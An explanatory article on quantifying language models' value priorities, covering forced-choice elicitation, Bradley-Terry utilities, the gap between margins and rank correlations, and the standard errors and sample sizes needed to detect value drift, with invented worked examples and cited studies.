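# Utility margins and rank order as evidence of changing value priorities in language models

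## How a language model's value priorities are turned into numbers

Language models often face requests in which two values conflict. For example, an honest answer may expose someone's private details, or a helpful one may do harm. Researchers measure which values a model favours, and how strongly, by presenting it with many of these conflicts, counting its choices and fitting one number to each value. Sorting the numbers gives a rank order of values, and the difference between any two numbers is called a margin.

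Some studies represent values as labels, and others use outcomes that stand for values. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) distilled sixteen labels, including truthfulness, privacy, care and creativity, from the documents in which Anthropic and OpenAI set out how their models should behave. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to a 10% fall in global poverty. If a model would rather save a child from a terminal illness than save an AI system's weights from deletion, it has ranked two outcomes, and a reader can infer something about the values behind that ranking.

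The numbers describe a model's choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one kind of thing over another, and takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

### From one forced choice to a choice probability

Researchers first collect the model's answers to forced-choice questions, which make it pick one of two options. In their prompt template, Mazeika and colleagues describe two states of the world as option A and option B, ask which the model would prefer, and allow only the letter as an answer.

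A single answer is weak evidence of a language model's preference, because the model draws its words from a probability distribution and can answer the same prompt with "A" one time and "B" the next. Mazeika and colleagues therefore ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how random the draw is).

A second problem, which repetition does not remove, is that many models favour the option in a particular position. Offered 3,000 dollars or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever of the two was option A. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to 10,000 dollars, it chose the money in both orders, and at 1,000 dollars it chose the car in both orders. They concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when the prompt forces a choice. In support, they found that averaging answers over both orders before fitting utilities improved predictions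 of held-out choices across a wide range of models.

A value's choice probability is the share of forced choices between it and another value in which the model picks it, averaged over both orders of presentation. Suppose a model picks honesty over avoiding harm nine times out of ten when honesty comes first, and four times out of ten when it comes second. The model's choice probability for honesty is 13 out of 20, or 0.65.

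Averaging cannot correct for the effect of the kind of question, which can be large. When Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the abstract which of two values mattered more, privacy ranked 14th of 16 for both models. When the same models had to choose between actions in detailed dilemmas, privacy ranked first. Wang and colleagues went further and had the model carry out the task it had picked. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) uses the same question as Mazeika and colleagues in two versions, one that requires an immediate answer letter and one that lets the model reason first. Choice probabilities depend on both the model and how it is asked, so they are comparable only if the method of asking is the same.

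### From choice probabilities to fitted utilities

Five values make ten pairs, and so ten choice probabilities. To get from these to one number per value, researchers assume a formula that links the numbers to the choices, and then look for the numbers that reproduce the choices best. The results are the fitted utilities. The commonest formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from match results:

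P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

The margin between values A and B is the difference between their utilities, uA − uB. It is in log-odds units, so it equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A, P / (1 − P), where P is the probability of choosing A over B. If P is 0.65, the odds are 0.65 to 0.35 and the margin is 0.62.

| Margin (log-odds) | Choice probability of the higher value | Same margin in Elo points |
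|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 87 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 174 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 347 |

The last column gives the same scale in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. Multiplying a log-odds margin by 400/ln(10), about 174, converts it to Elo points. Wang and colleagues report their results in this unit, and for most of their twenty models, the favourite and least favourite types of question were more than 600 points apart. A gap of 600 points equals a log-odds margin of 3.45, or a choice probability of 97%.

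Researchers usually fit the utilities by maximum likelihood. For each pair, they multiply the number of times A beat B by the logarithm of P(A over B), do the same for B's wins, and add up the results over all pairs. The fitted utilities are the ones that make this sum as large as possible. With these utilities, each value's predicted number of wins over all its contests equals its actual number. The margin between privacy and helpfulness therefore depends on both their direct contests and how each fared against honesty. The formula contains only differences between utilities, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, and a utility of 1.6 has meaning only in comparison with another.

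When a set of values is large, asking a model about every pair repeatedly is impractical. The 500 outcomes used by Mazeika and colleagues, for example, make 124,750 pairs. They started with a random sample of pairs, fitted the utilities, and then chose further pairs mainly from those whose utilities were close together and whose outcomes had been compared few times. This concentrates the comparisons on pairs whose order is most uncertain.

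Wang and colleagues randomised the order of the options instead of averaging over both orders, and added a position term to the Bradley-Terry formula so that the fit estimates the model's lean towards one position and removes it. In their experiment with questions, six of the twenty models leaned by 200 Elo points or more, enough for one position to win about 76% of the time between equally favoured options. The two corrections can give different margins. If the true margin is 0.5 and there is a constant pull of 2 log-odds units towards the first option, the model picks the higher value 92% of the time when it comes first and 18% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which on its own implies a margin of only 0.21, whereas a fit with a position term would recover the 0.5. Averaging therefore makes the margins too small if the pull is present on every question, but it does little harm if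 models lean on position only when they are close to indifferent, as Mazeika and colleagues think.

Mazeika and colleagues did not use Bradley-Terry. Their formula goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who in 1927, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, gave each item a position on a scale and also a dispersion, meaning how much the impression it makes varies from one occasion to the next. In the version for language models, the utility of each outcome follows a normal distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ², and the distributions are independent:

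P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the means are one unit apart, the choice probability is 0.76 when both variances are 1 and 0.64 when both are 4.

Thurstone worked out the reverse case in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Judges prefer specimen B to specimen A in 71% of comparisons, and specimen C to specimen B in 71%. Yet C lies one and a half times as far from B as B lies from A, because the impressions that B and C make vary more. Bradley-Terry has no separate variances and would give both pairs the same margin, 0.90. For most pairs the two formulas give similar answers, which can be compared by converting the choice probability to log-odds. For example, a Thurstone choice probability of 0.76 corresponds to a margin of 1.15. Both formulas can estimate only the ratio of utility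 to noise, so a margin depends on the noise as well as on how far apart two values are.

A large utility margin shows that a model chooses one option almost every time, but it doesn't measure how much the difference between the options matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) illustrates this with two comparisons. Nearly everybody prefers a text without a spelling mistake to the same text with one, and nearly everybody prefers accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. Both choice probabilities are close to 100%, so Bradley-Terry assigns the two improvements the same importance.

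Margins can differ greatly between models. Tim, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, fitted Bradley-Terry to a public dataset of 43,960 questions that set 3,302 value labels against each other. GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-4 both placed "dramatic craft" above "narrative restraint", but the margin was 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4. These margins correspond to an 85% and a 99.9% probability of choosing dramatic craft. The 99.9% figure needs caution because it implies fewer than one contrary choice in a thousand, and each label appears in only about 27 questions on average. That is too few to measure such a low rate directly, so the estimate depends on the formula and on the two labels' contests with other labels. The fit also predicted some models' choices much better than others'. On held-out questions, it picked the winning value 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 62.4% for OpenAI's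 o4-mini, compared with 50% for guessing.

Dilemmas complicate the scoring because several values can support the same action. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), when a model chooses an action, every value supporting it is credited with a win and every value supporting the rejected action with a loss. A value's rating therefore depends partly on which other values tend to appear with it. Chiu and colleagues computed Elo ratings from such contests and converted them to ranks from 1 to 16, which discarded the distances between the ratings.

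### Five values with invented numbers

The following fitted utilities for an invented model with five values illustrate the difference between an order and a set of margins.

| Value | Fitted utility | Margin over the next value | Choice probability against the next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 1.6 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Avoiding harm | 1.1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Privacy | 0.6 | 0.05 | 51% |
| Helpfulness | 0.55 | 1.15 | 76% |
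| Creativity | −0.6 | – | – |

The margin between any two values is the sum of the adjacent margins between them in the ranking. Honesty's utility is 1.0 higher than privacy's, which gives a 73% probability that the model chooses honesty over privacy, and 2.2 higher than creativity's, which gives 90%. Predictions depend only on differences between utilities, so adding 1 to all five would leave every prediction the same, and creativity's negative utility does not mean that the model is averse to it.

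The five values are ranked from 1 to 5 at even intervals, but the margins between them vary. Privacy and helpfulness are nearly tied, so the model would pick privacy in about 51 of 100 forced choices between them. Helpfulness and creativity are also next to each other in the ranking, but the model picks helpfulness over creativity about three times in four.

### Why anybody measures twice

A measurement of this kind describes a model only at the time of testing, and models change. Providers update them without changing their names, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Businesses also fine-tune them for special tasks, and training pipelines feed a model's own filtered outputs back into it. Any of these changes can alter behaviour on tasks very different from the one that prompted the change. In one case Kaplan cites, researchers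 tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

*Value Drifts* (2025) tracks how a model's values change by comparing its stances on contested topics across checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training. Fine-tuning on example conversations changed those stances, often very early, and the direction of the change depended on the examples. On immigration, one dataset led to a high share of neutral answers and another to more answers in favour.

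A model's choices can change once it has a memory, even if its weights stay fixed. Assistants now keep a history of past conversations, and *BeliefShift* (2026) cites research in which accumulated context shifts a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to detect. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies personal agents that save claims they have accepted and reuse them in later chats.

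Suppose the developers of the invented model fine-tune it and ask all the questions again. The order of its values, from honesty down to creativity, could stay the same even if honesty's lead over avoiding harm shrank from 0.5 to 0.1, so that the model picked honesty 52 or 53 times in a hundred instead of 62. The order would then hide what may be a real change. Privacy and helpfulness, on the other hand, could change places after a shift of little more than 0.05, or about one choice in a hundred, and the new order would exaggerate a very small change. The next questions are what the margins show that the order does not, and how far they can be trusted.

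## What rank correlations keep and what they discard

Researchers often compare a model's value order at two dates using a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two orders agree. The two common ones, Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau, are calculated only from the values' positions, so they do not reflect the fitted utilities or the margins between them.

### Computing rho and tau

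Spearman's rho depends on how many places each value has moved. If d is the difference between a value's two positions and n is the number of values, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For Kendall's tau, one takes every pair of values and checks whether the two stand in the same order at both dates. If C pairs do and D pairs do not, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. With five values there are 10 pairs, and n(n² − 1) is 120.

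Suppose honesty, first among the five invented values, drops to third, behind avoiding harm and privacy. Honesty has moved two places and the other two one place each, so Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and rho is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Two of the ten pairs have changed order, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Suppose instead that honesty swaps with avoiding harm, and privacy swaps with helpfulness. Tau is still 0.6 because two pairs have again changed order, but Σd² is only 4, so rho is 0.8. Rho is calculated from squared differences in rank, so one two-place move lowers it more than two one-place moves.

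If no value changes position, every d is zero and so is D. Rho and tau are then both exactly 1, however the utilities have changed. For example, the five utilities could shrink from 1.6, 1.1, 0.6, 0.55 and −0.6 to 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The model would then pick honesty over creativity 51% of the time, down from 90%, and would have almost no priorities left.

### A large change and a trivial one

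Rank correlations also miss smaller changes. Suppose an update lowers honesty's utility from 1.6 to 1.15 and leaves the other four values' utilities unchanged. Honesty's margin over avoiding harm falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and its choice probability falls from 62.2% to 51.2%. The clear preference for honesty has nearly disappeared, but the order of the five values is the same, so both correlations are 1.

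Suppose a different update swaps the utilities of privacy and helpfulness, which were 0.6 and 0.55. The signed margin between them goes from 0.05 to −0.05, and the probability of choosing privacy falls only from 51.2% to 48.8%. Two values have each moved one place, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. One of the ten pairs has changed order, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A developer who investigated every update with a rho below 0.95 would investigate this one but not the change in honesty.

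The size of the drop also depends on how many values are in the set. With sixteen values, swapping two neighbours lowers rho only to 0.997 and tau to 0.983, whether the two values were almost tied or far apart.

One partial repair is to treat near-ties as ties. Tied values share the average of their positions, and both correlations have versions that allow for this. If any margin below 0.1 counts as a tie, privacy and helpfulness share position 3.5 before and after their swap, and both correlations stay at 1. Honesty's fall now lowers both correlations, because it creates a new tie at the top. Rho is 0.97, and tau-b, the version of tau for ties, is 0.94. This puts the two updates in the right order of importance. But the threshold is arbitrary, and a fall in the margin from 0.5 to 0.15 would still leave both correlations at 1. A sensible threshold also depends on the sampling error of the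 margins.

### Where ranks have the advantage

Rank correlation can compare measures that have no common unit, such as Elo points and benchmark scores, because it uses only the order of the items. Chiu and colleagues used it to test whether a model's values predict its behaviour on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which a higher score means safer behaviour. They ranked 28 models by the Elo rating of each value and again by HarmBench score. Models that gave privacy a higher rating tended to be safer (rho = 0.51), while those that gave care a higher rating tended to be less safe (rho = −0.48).

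Comparing people with models raises the same difficulty, since a given questionnaire score may not mean the same thing for both. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) examines whether models share several features of human value structure, including how people rank values, and finds that the results depend on how the model is prompted.

Rank correlations also do not change under any monotone rescaling, meaning any conversion that keeps larger numbers larger. This is useful because some software reports a Bradley-Terry fit as utilities, as above, and some reports the same fit as "strengths", which are the exponentials of the utilities. The invented model's strengths are 4.95, 3.00, 1.82, 1.73 and 0.55, and they predict exactly the same choices as its utilities. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the utilities and the strengths is 0.94, which a reader could mistake for a modest change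 in the model's values, while rho and tau are both 1.

Some evidence suggests that comparisons are steadier than direct ratings. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) took 10,000 texts for each value in a standard psychological list and had several language models score how strongly each text expressed the value, from −10 to 10. Scores for the same text and value ranged from strongly negative to positive depending on the model, and small changes in context also altered them. A method based on ranking the texts varied much less between models and prompts, and it agreed better with human labels. This supports asking for comparisons but not discarding the distances, since the ranking method also produces estimates of intensity. Fitting utilities to forced choices similarly estimates distances from comparisons.

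A related result suggests that the strength of a rating is less stable than its direction. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) varied the framing of the context, the definitions of the values and the response scale. Ratings of whether a situation encouraged a value, discouraged it or did neither were generally consistent across prompts, and differed mainly in how strongly. A margin measures strength, so keeping the prompt fixed matters more when comparing margins across two dates than when comparing orders.

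### Measures that use the distances

Four other summaries use the utilities or the choice probabilities. The table gives them for the two invented updates, with means taken over all ten pairs.

| Summary | Honesty falls from 1.6 to 1.15 | Privacy and helpfulness swap |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 1 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | 0.8 |
| Pearson correlation of utilities | 0.976 | 0.999 |
| Cosine similarity of utilities | 0.987 | 0.999 |
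| Mean absolute change in margins | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Mean absolute change in choice probability | 3.5 points | 0.9 points |

All four measures rank the two updates in the opposite order from rho and tau, with the fall in honesty as the larger change. They differ in how useful their values are.

The Pearson correlation subtracts the mean from each set of utilities and then measures how closely the two sets are proportional. Honesty's fall does affect it, but the result, 0.976, still looks like near-perfect agreement because creativity is far below the other values at both dates and dominates the calculation. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract the mean, so it depends on the zero point, which is arbitrary for fitted utilities. Adding 1 to all five utilities at both dates raises the cosine similarity for honesty's fall from 0.987 to 0.996. The two measures are identical if the utilities have a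 mean of zero at both dates. Multiplying all the utilities at one date by the same positive number changes neither measure, so both would be exactly 1 if every utility halved between the dates.

The mean absolute change in margins is in log-odds, so it can be interpreted directly. When honesty falls by 0.45, its margins over the four other values fall by 0.45 and the other six margins stay the same, so the mean is 4 × 0.45 / 10 = 0.18. The same fall produces a smaller mean in a larger set of values. With sixteen values, it would affect 15 of 120 pairs, and the mean would be 0.056. It therefore helps to report the largest change too, or to list the change for each value.

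Averaging changes in choice probability gives more weight to pairs that started close. Honesty's margins over avoiding harm and over creativity both fall by 0.45, but the probability of choosing honesty falls by 11 points against avoiding harm and by only 5 against creativity, because honesty started much further ahead of creativity. This average is probably the best single number for estimating how often the model will now choose differently. It is a poor measure of changes in lopsided pairs, where a margin that grows from 4 to 6 raises the choice probability only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

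Some recent work on language models does report sizes. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025), which covers the value profiles of 75 models, scores similarity in shape separately from similarity in distance, and the two scores can rank models differently. Cohere's Command R7B scored 0.983 for shape and 0.514 for distance. Google's Gemma 3 4B had a worse shape score, 0.832, but a better distance score, 0.563, and about half the centred root-mean-square error (0.776 against 1.401). A reader who saw only the shape scores would wrongly take Command R7B to be the closer match in size.

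*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) reports that models' priorities shifted from pleasure and exploration towards security and goals when the models had to make a binding choice with high stakes and little time. The shift was about as large as the one seen when researchers move from abstract questions to concrete conflicts. When the study used negative framing, which pushes a model to turn against a value, the scores for six values, including hedonism, power and tradition, fell below zero in all ten models. A rank order could not have shown this because it has no zero point. If all ten values lost the same amount, several could turn negative without changing the order. Utilities fitted to forced choices also lack a zero point, so they have the same limitation.

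Aligning a model with one target value, by prompting or fine-tuning, can also shift its other values. Chen and Shen (2026) propose a way to quantify these trade-offs in *Value Alignment Tax*. A single correlation, whether of ranks or utilities, is little use for this purpose because it does not show which values moved.

### How published studies compare value orders

Rank comparisons came into this field partly from psychology. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) borrowed a measure called ipsative stability, the correlation between the order of one person's values on two occasions. Instead of two occasions, they compared conversations on different topics, such as chess, grammar or a joke, and gave each model a standard questionnaire on ten values afterwards. Of 21 models, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct was the most stable, with a correlation of 0.84, while the base version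 of LLaMa-2-70b had a correlation of 0.17. These models are old, but a low correlation is still hard to interpret. Changing the topic may have changed LLaMa-2's priorities, or the model may have scored all ten values about the same in every conversation, so that random variation was enough to reorder them.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) fix the distances in advance by having people and models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns, each with a set number of places. They ask each language model for a strict ranking and assign the columns by rule. This makes humans and models directly comparable, but a model with strong moral priorities gets the same spread of columns as one with weak priorities. Swaps within a column also disappear, which removes some of the noise from near-ties, although two nearly tied statements on either side of a column boundary can still change columns.

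The most detailed rank-based study of AI safety values is LitmusValues, the source of the sixteen labels used earlier. Chiu and colleagues generated more than 10,000 dilemmas, kept 3,000, and ran them on more than 20 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had identified the values behind the two possible actions in each dilemma.

Some differences in rank clearly correspond to differences in behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 placed care in their top three, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet placed it 10th and 11th. In one dilemma, an AI writing teacher who is supposed to grade only technique finds a coded cry for help in a student's essay. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to a human, and GPT-4.1 and Claude did not.

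The study's most striking rank correlations compare what models say they value with what they choose. Chiu and colleagues put 1,200 abstract questions to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, covering every pair of the sixteen values in both orders and five wordings. The correlation (rho) between the ranking from these questions and the ranking from the dilemmas was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude. Assuming no ties, the formula for rho gives a sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) of 758 for GPT-4o and 896 for Claude, where two unrelated rankings would average 680. Privacy alone, which moves from 14th to 1st, contributes 13² = 169 to each total, or about a fifth.

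Near-ties seem unlikely to explain these low correlations. If the abstract questions had left the sixteen values almost level, their order would be largely random and rho would be close to zero. But an order made up mostly of near-ties would probably have changed noticeably when the researchers added a definition of each value to the questions. The order barely changed, with a rho between the two versions of 0.976 for GPT-4o and 0.991 for Claude. These figures correspond to a Σd² of 16, which would result if all eight pairs of neighbours traded places, and a Σd² of 6, which would result from three such swaps. The gap between stated and chosen values therefore looks real, though its size in log-odds is unknown.

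Similar ranks are weaker evidence that values are stable. Chiu and colleagues compared o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 at several levels of reasoning effort, saw little difference in the ranks, and suggested that values do not vary with reasoning effort. The ranks support only the narrower claim that the order hardly varies. They would have been the same if longer reasoning had halved every margin, or brought privacy down almost level with the value below it.

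Average rank differences are also hard to interpret, because the difference in utility between one place and the next varies. In the same study, justice ranked an average of 6.9 places higher across ten models when an action affected humans than when it affected other AI systems, and communication ranked 6.3 places lower. These are large moves in a list of sixteen, but justice may have passed seven closely bunched values or seven widely spaced ones, which would mean very different changes in behaviour. Tim's fits of 3,302 value labels show how much the spacing can vary. "Dramatic craft" and "narrative restraint" are 562 places apart in GPT-4.1-mini's order and 974 in Grok-4's. The distance in places is 1.7 times as large for Grok-4, but the utility margin is 4.1 times as large.

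### Could near-ties explain unstable rankings?

In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, subtitled "LLM Value Rankings are Not Stable", Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that value orders are unstable. They tried to change the value rankings of eight models from three families with six kinds of prompt: direct instruction, rubrics, in-context learning, scenarios, persuasion and personas. The prompts changed the rankings of large models much more easily than those of small ones. Scenarios were the most effective at changing rankings, and they could also help to entrench them.

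Near-ties could account for part of this result. The abstract reports changes in rankings but no margins, so readers can't tell how much of the movement was between values that were almost level. Suppose a prompt lowers the utility of one value by 0.2 in two models. That value drops several places in a model where the values just below it are 0.05 apart, but may not move in one where they are 0.5 apart. Large models could therefore look more susceptible simply because their values are closer together.

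But there are also reasons to expect real shifts in the margins. Direct instructions and personas are requests for different behavior, and a model that follows instructions well should comply. Large models are generally better at following instructions, which would explain the effect of size without any near-ties. Near-ties alone would also not easily explain why scenarios are the most persuasive method, since nearly any prompt should reorder values that are almost tied.

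Comparing the signed margin for each pair of values before and after the prompt would help to settle the question. If a pair's margin went from 0.05 to −0.05, a near-tie happened to flip, but a move from 0.8 to −0.8 is a real change of priority, with the choice probability falling from 69% to 31%. The comparison should include pairs that kept their order, because a prompt that cut many margins from 0.8 to 0.1 would have a large effect without changing any ranks.

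## Estimating the margin between two adjacent values

A signed margin can go from 0.05 to −0.05 because the model has changed, or because both measurements contain random error. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the margin's standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated margin and the true one. The researcher also needs a way of choosing pairs that does not bias the estimates.

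### The likelihood and the standard error

Suppose a model picks honesty over avoiding harm k times in n independent forced choices. If P is the choice probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives for a margin m, the log-likelihood of m is

k ln P + (n − k) ln(1 − P)

This is highest when P equals k/n, so the estimated margin is ln(k / (n − k)). The more sharply the curve bends at its peak, the fewer other margins fit the data nearly as well, and the smaller the standard error:

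SE = 1 / √(nP(1 − P))

If a model chooses one value over the other in 62 of 100 trials, the margin is 0.49, with a standard error of 0.21. The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 0.09 to 0.89, which corresponds to choice probabilities of 52% to 71%.

With five values, the log-likelihood is the sum of ten such terms, one for each pair. It depends only on differences between utilities, so it has no single highest point until the researcher fixes the zero. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, require the utilities to add up to zero. Earlier statisticians set one reference item to zero instead. The choice affects the standard error of each utility but not that of a margin, which follows from

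Var(uA − uB) = Var(uA) + Var(uB) − 2 Cov(uA, uB)

The covariance measures how much the errors in the two utilities tend to move together. The table shows both constraints for the invented model, with 100 comparisons of each pair.

| Constraint | SE of honesty | SE of avoiding harm | Covariance | SE of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities add up to zero | 0.096 | 0.088 | −0.0015 | 0.141 |
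| Creativity set to zero | 0.166 | 0.158 | 0.0162 | 0.141 |

Leaving out the covariance would give a standard error of 0.130 in the first case and 0.229 in the second. When creativity is the reference, any error in its utility shifts the estimates for honesty and avoiding harm by the same amount, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Without the covariance, the margin of 0.5 would appear to be 2.2 standard errors from zero instead of 3.5.

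Gao and colleagues show that in large sets, if the utilities add up to zero, the covariances become negligible and the variance of a utility is approximately 1 divided by the sum of P(1 − P) over all the comparisons that include it. With five values, this approximation gives a standard error of 0.161 for honesty's margin over avoiding harm, which is noticeably too large. With sixteen evenly matched values, the standard error is only about 3% too large.

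### What indirect comparisons add

The standard error of 0.141 is smaller than the 0.206 that 100 direct comparisons alone would give, because the fit also uses indirect evidence. With only honesty, avoiding harm and privacy in the fit, honesty's margin over avoiding harm can be estimated directly, or indirectly by subtracting avoiding harm's margin over privacy from honesty's margin over privacy. The indirect estimate's variance is the sum of those two margins' variances, so its standard error is larger, at 0.306. The fit in effect averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one, which lowers the standard error to 0.171. Adding helpfulness and creativity provides more indirect estimates and lowers it to 0.141, which would otherwise take 213 direct comparisons.

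In *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019) treat each compared pair as a resistor joining two items. With enough comparisons, the estimation error is proportional to the square root of the network's resistance. Extra routes between two items lower the resistance and therefore the error. When a researcher compares every pair equally often and the values are evenly matched, these routes increase the information about a margin by a factor of half the number of values, which is 2.5 for five values and 8 for sixteen.

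Some rankings get almost all their precision from indirect comparisons. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by asking each model about every pair once in each order, which yields two answers per pair for each wording of the question. From two answers alone, the estimated gap between evenly matched options has a standard error of 1.41. In a set of 100 such options, indirect comparisons would reduce that to 0.2, or 35 Elo points. The dashboard's data files include a confidence interval for each rating, but readers cannot calculate the interval for a gap between two ratings without their covariance.

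Indirect evidence is reliable only if the Bradley-Terry formula holds, which requires honesty's margin over avoiding harm to equal the sum of the margins along any other chain of comparisons linking the two. A model could break this rule if, for example, its developers trained it specifically on dilemmas between honesty and harm. Suppose it then splits that pair 50–50 but makes all its other choices as before. The fitted margin falls only from 0.5 to about 0.26, because the direct comparisons carry just under half the weight. The fitted utilities alone would not show the tie, so the direct log-odds are worth reporting next to the fitted margin, even though they are noisier.

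### How many comparisons it takes

The standard error also gives the sample size needed to detect a change. By convention, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting one where there is none. For two margins m₁ and m₂ measured at two dates, the number of direct comparisons needed at each date is

n = 7.85 × [1/(P₁(1 − P₁)) + 1/(P₂(1 − P₂))] / (m₁ − m₂)²

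The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are quantiles of the standard normal distribution. When one margin is tested against an exact tie, m₂ is zero and only that margin's term stays in the brackets.

| Question | Independent comparisons of the pair |
|---|---|
| Has a margin fallen from 0.5 to 0.05 (62.2% to 51.2%)? | 320 at each date |
| Has a margin fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 (62.2% to 56.2%)? | 1,045 at each date |
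| Has a margin gone from 0.05 to −0.05 (51.2% to 48.8%)? | 6,280 at each date |
| Does a margin of 0.5 differ from a tie? | 134 |
| Does a margin of 0.05 differ from a tie? | roughly 12,500 |

The number of comparisons needed rises with the square of the precision required. A modest study can detect honesty's fall from a clear lead to a near-tie, but establishing that privacy ranks above helpfulness would take more comparisons than most studies can collect, and confirming that the two have swapped is not much easier. Indirect comparisons through other values reduce the number needed for each pair. In the five-value set, about 150 comparisons of every pair, or 1,500 in total at each date, would detect honesty's fall, and the same data could be used to estimate all ten margins. These counts exclude refusals and neutral answers, which need a model of ties. They also don't establish whether a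 fall is specific to one pair or part of a change in scale that affects all of them.

### Why ten answers to one prompt are not ten comparisons

Repeating a prompt makes the estimate for that prompt more precise, but it provides much less information about the model's general priority between two values, because the model's choice can vary between dilemmas. For example, a model may nearly always choose honesty when the harm is hurt feelings, but seldom when it is a risk of suicide.

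Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which questions the researcher happened to use and a part that comes from the random draw of answers. Only the second part shrinks with repetition. In his worked example, the probability of a given answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, which makes the first part 1/12 and the second 1/6. With N prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the average is

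(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / N

With N prompts, the variance of the estimate is 1/(4N) for one answer per prompt and 1/(10N) for ten. Ten answers to a prompt are therefore equivalent to 2.5 independent comparisons, and adding more answers can't raise that above three. Getting the equivalent of the 320 independent comparisons needed to detect honesty's fall would take 128 prompts with ten answers each. Using 32 prompts with ten answers each would also produce 320 answers, but they would be equivalent to only 80 independent comparisons.

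Repeated runs add the least information at a temperature of 0, where the answers are nearly identical. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) gave twenty models 225 scenarios, each with two defensible options, and ran every scenario 30 or 50 times. Across models, the median correlation between answers to the same scenario was 0.985. Each model produced between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers, but these were equivalent to only 214 to 296 independent answers, or roughly one per scenario. Treating 30 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

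Mazeika and colleagues collected 20 answers per pair of outcomes, using two versions of one question. This is reasonable if the outcome as worded is what matters, such as receiving a kayak. For a broad value like honesty, this method would measure the reaction to a single wording very precisely but the general priority poorly. A larger budget is usually better spent on more prompts. If the model answers immediately with a letter and the provider reveals the probability of each letter, no repeats are needed, and Miller recommends using those probabilities directly.

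Using the same prompts at both dates also makes the estimated change more precise, because some of the variation between prompts cancels. A dilemma that favours honesty at the first date will probably favour it at the second. In another of Miller's examples, comparing two models whose scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5 takes a third fewer questions for the same precision. Scores from two checkpoints of the same model are probably more strongly correlated, so the saving should be larger.

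The most practical way to get an interval that allows for all this is a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random redraws of the data. The software library *evalci* (2026) draws whole clusters instead of single answers, where a cluster can be all the repeated answers to one question. For a change in a margin, the steps are:

1. From the prompts for each pair of values, draw as many as there were originally, with replacement. Each drawn prompt brings all its answers with it, including every repeat, both option orders and both dates.
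2. Fit the utilities separately for each date.
3. Record the signed margin at each date and the difference between them.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times, the number Didenko and colleagues used, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

In dilemmas where several values support each action, one prompt provides evidence about many pairs, so the resampling should draw whole dilemmas rather than draw separately for each pair. The method also needs a reasonable number of prompts. With only one per pair, every redraw returns the same prompt, and the interval reflects none of the variation between wordings. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows with simulated data that intervals based on the normal curve are also unreliable with few data points, even when corrected for clusters. A Bayesian model that represents the clusters explicitly did better. Didenko and colleagues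 cite a rule of thumb of at least 50 clusters.

### Intervals for ranks

When the margins between items are uncertain, so are their ranks. Gao and colleagues estimate the range of ranks that a chosen item could hold. They put an ordinary 95% interval around its utility and slightly wider intervals around all the others, so that all the intervals are very likely to be correct at once. If n₁ of the other intervals lie entirely above the chosen item's and n₂ lie entirely below, its rank among n items is between n₁ + 1 and n − n₂. The method assumes a large set of items with no extreme margins. In their simulations, which used one comparison per sampled pair, the normal approximation was very accurate for sets of about 500 items or more.

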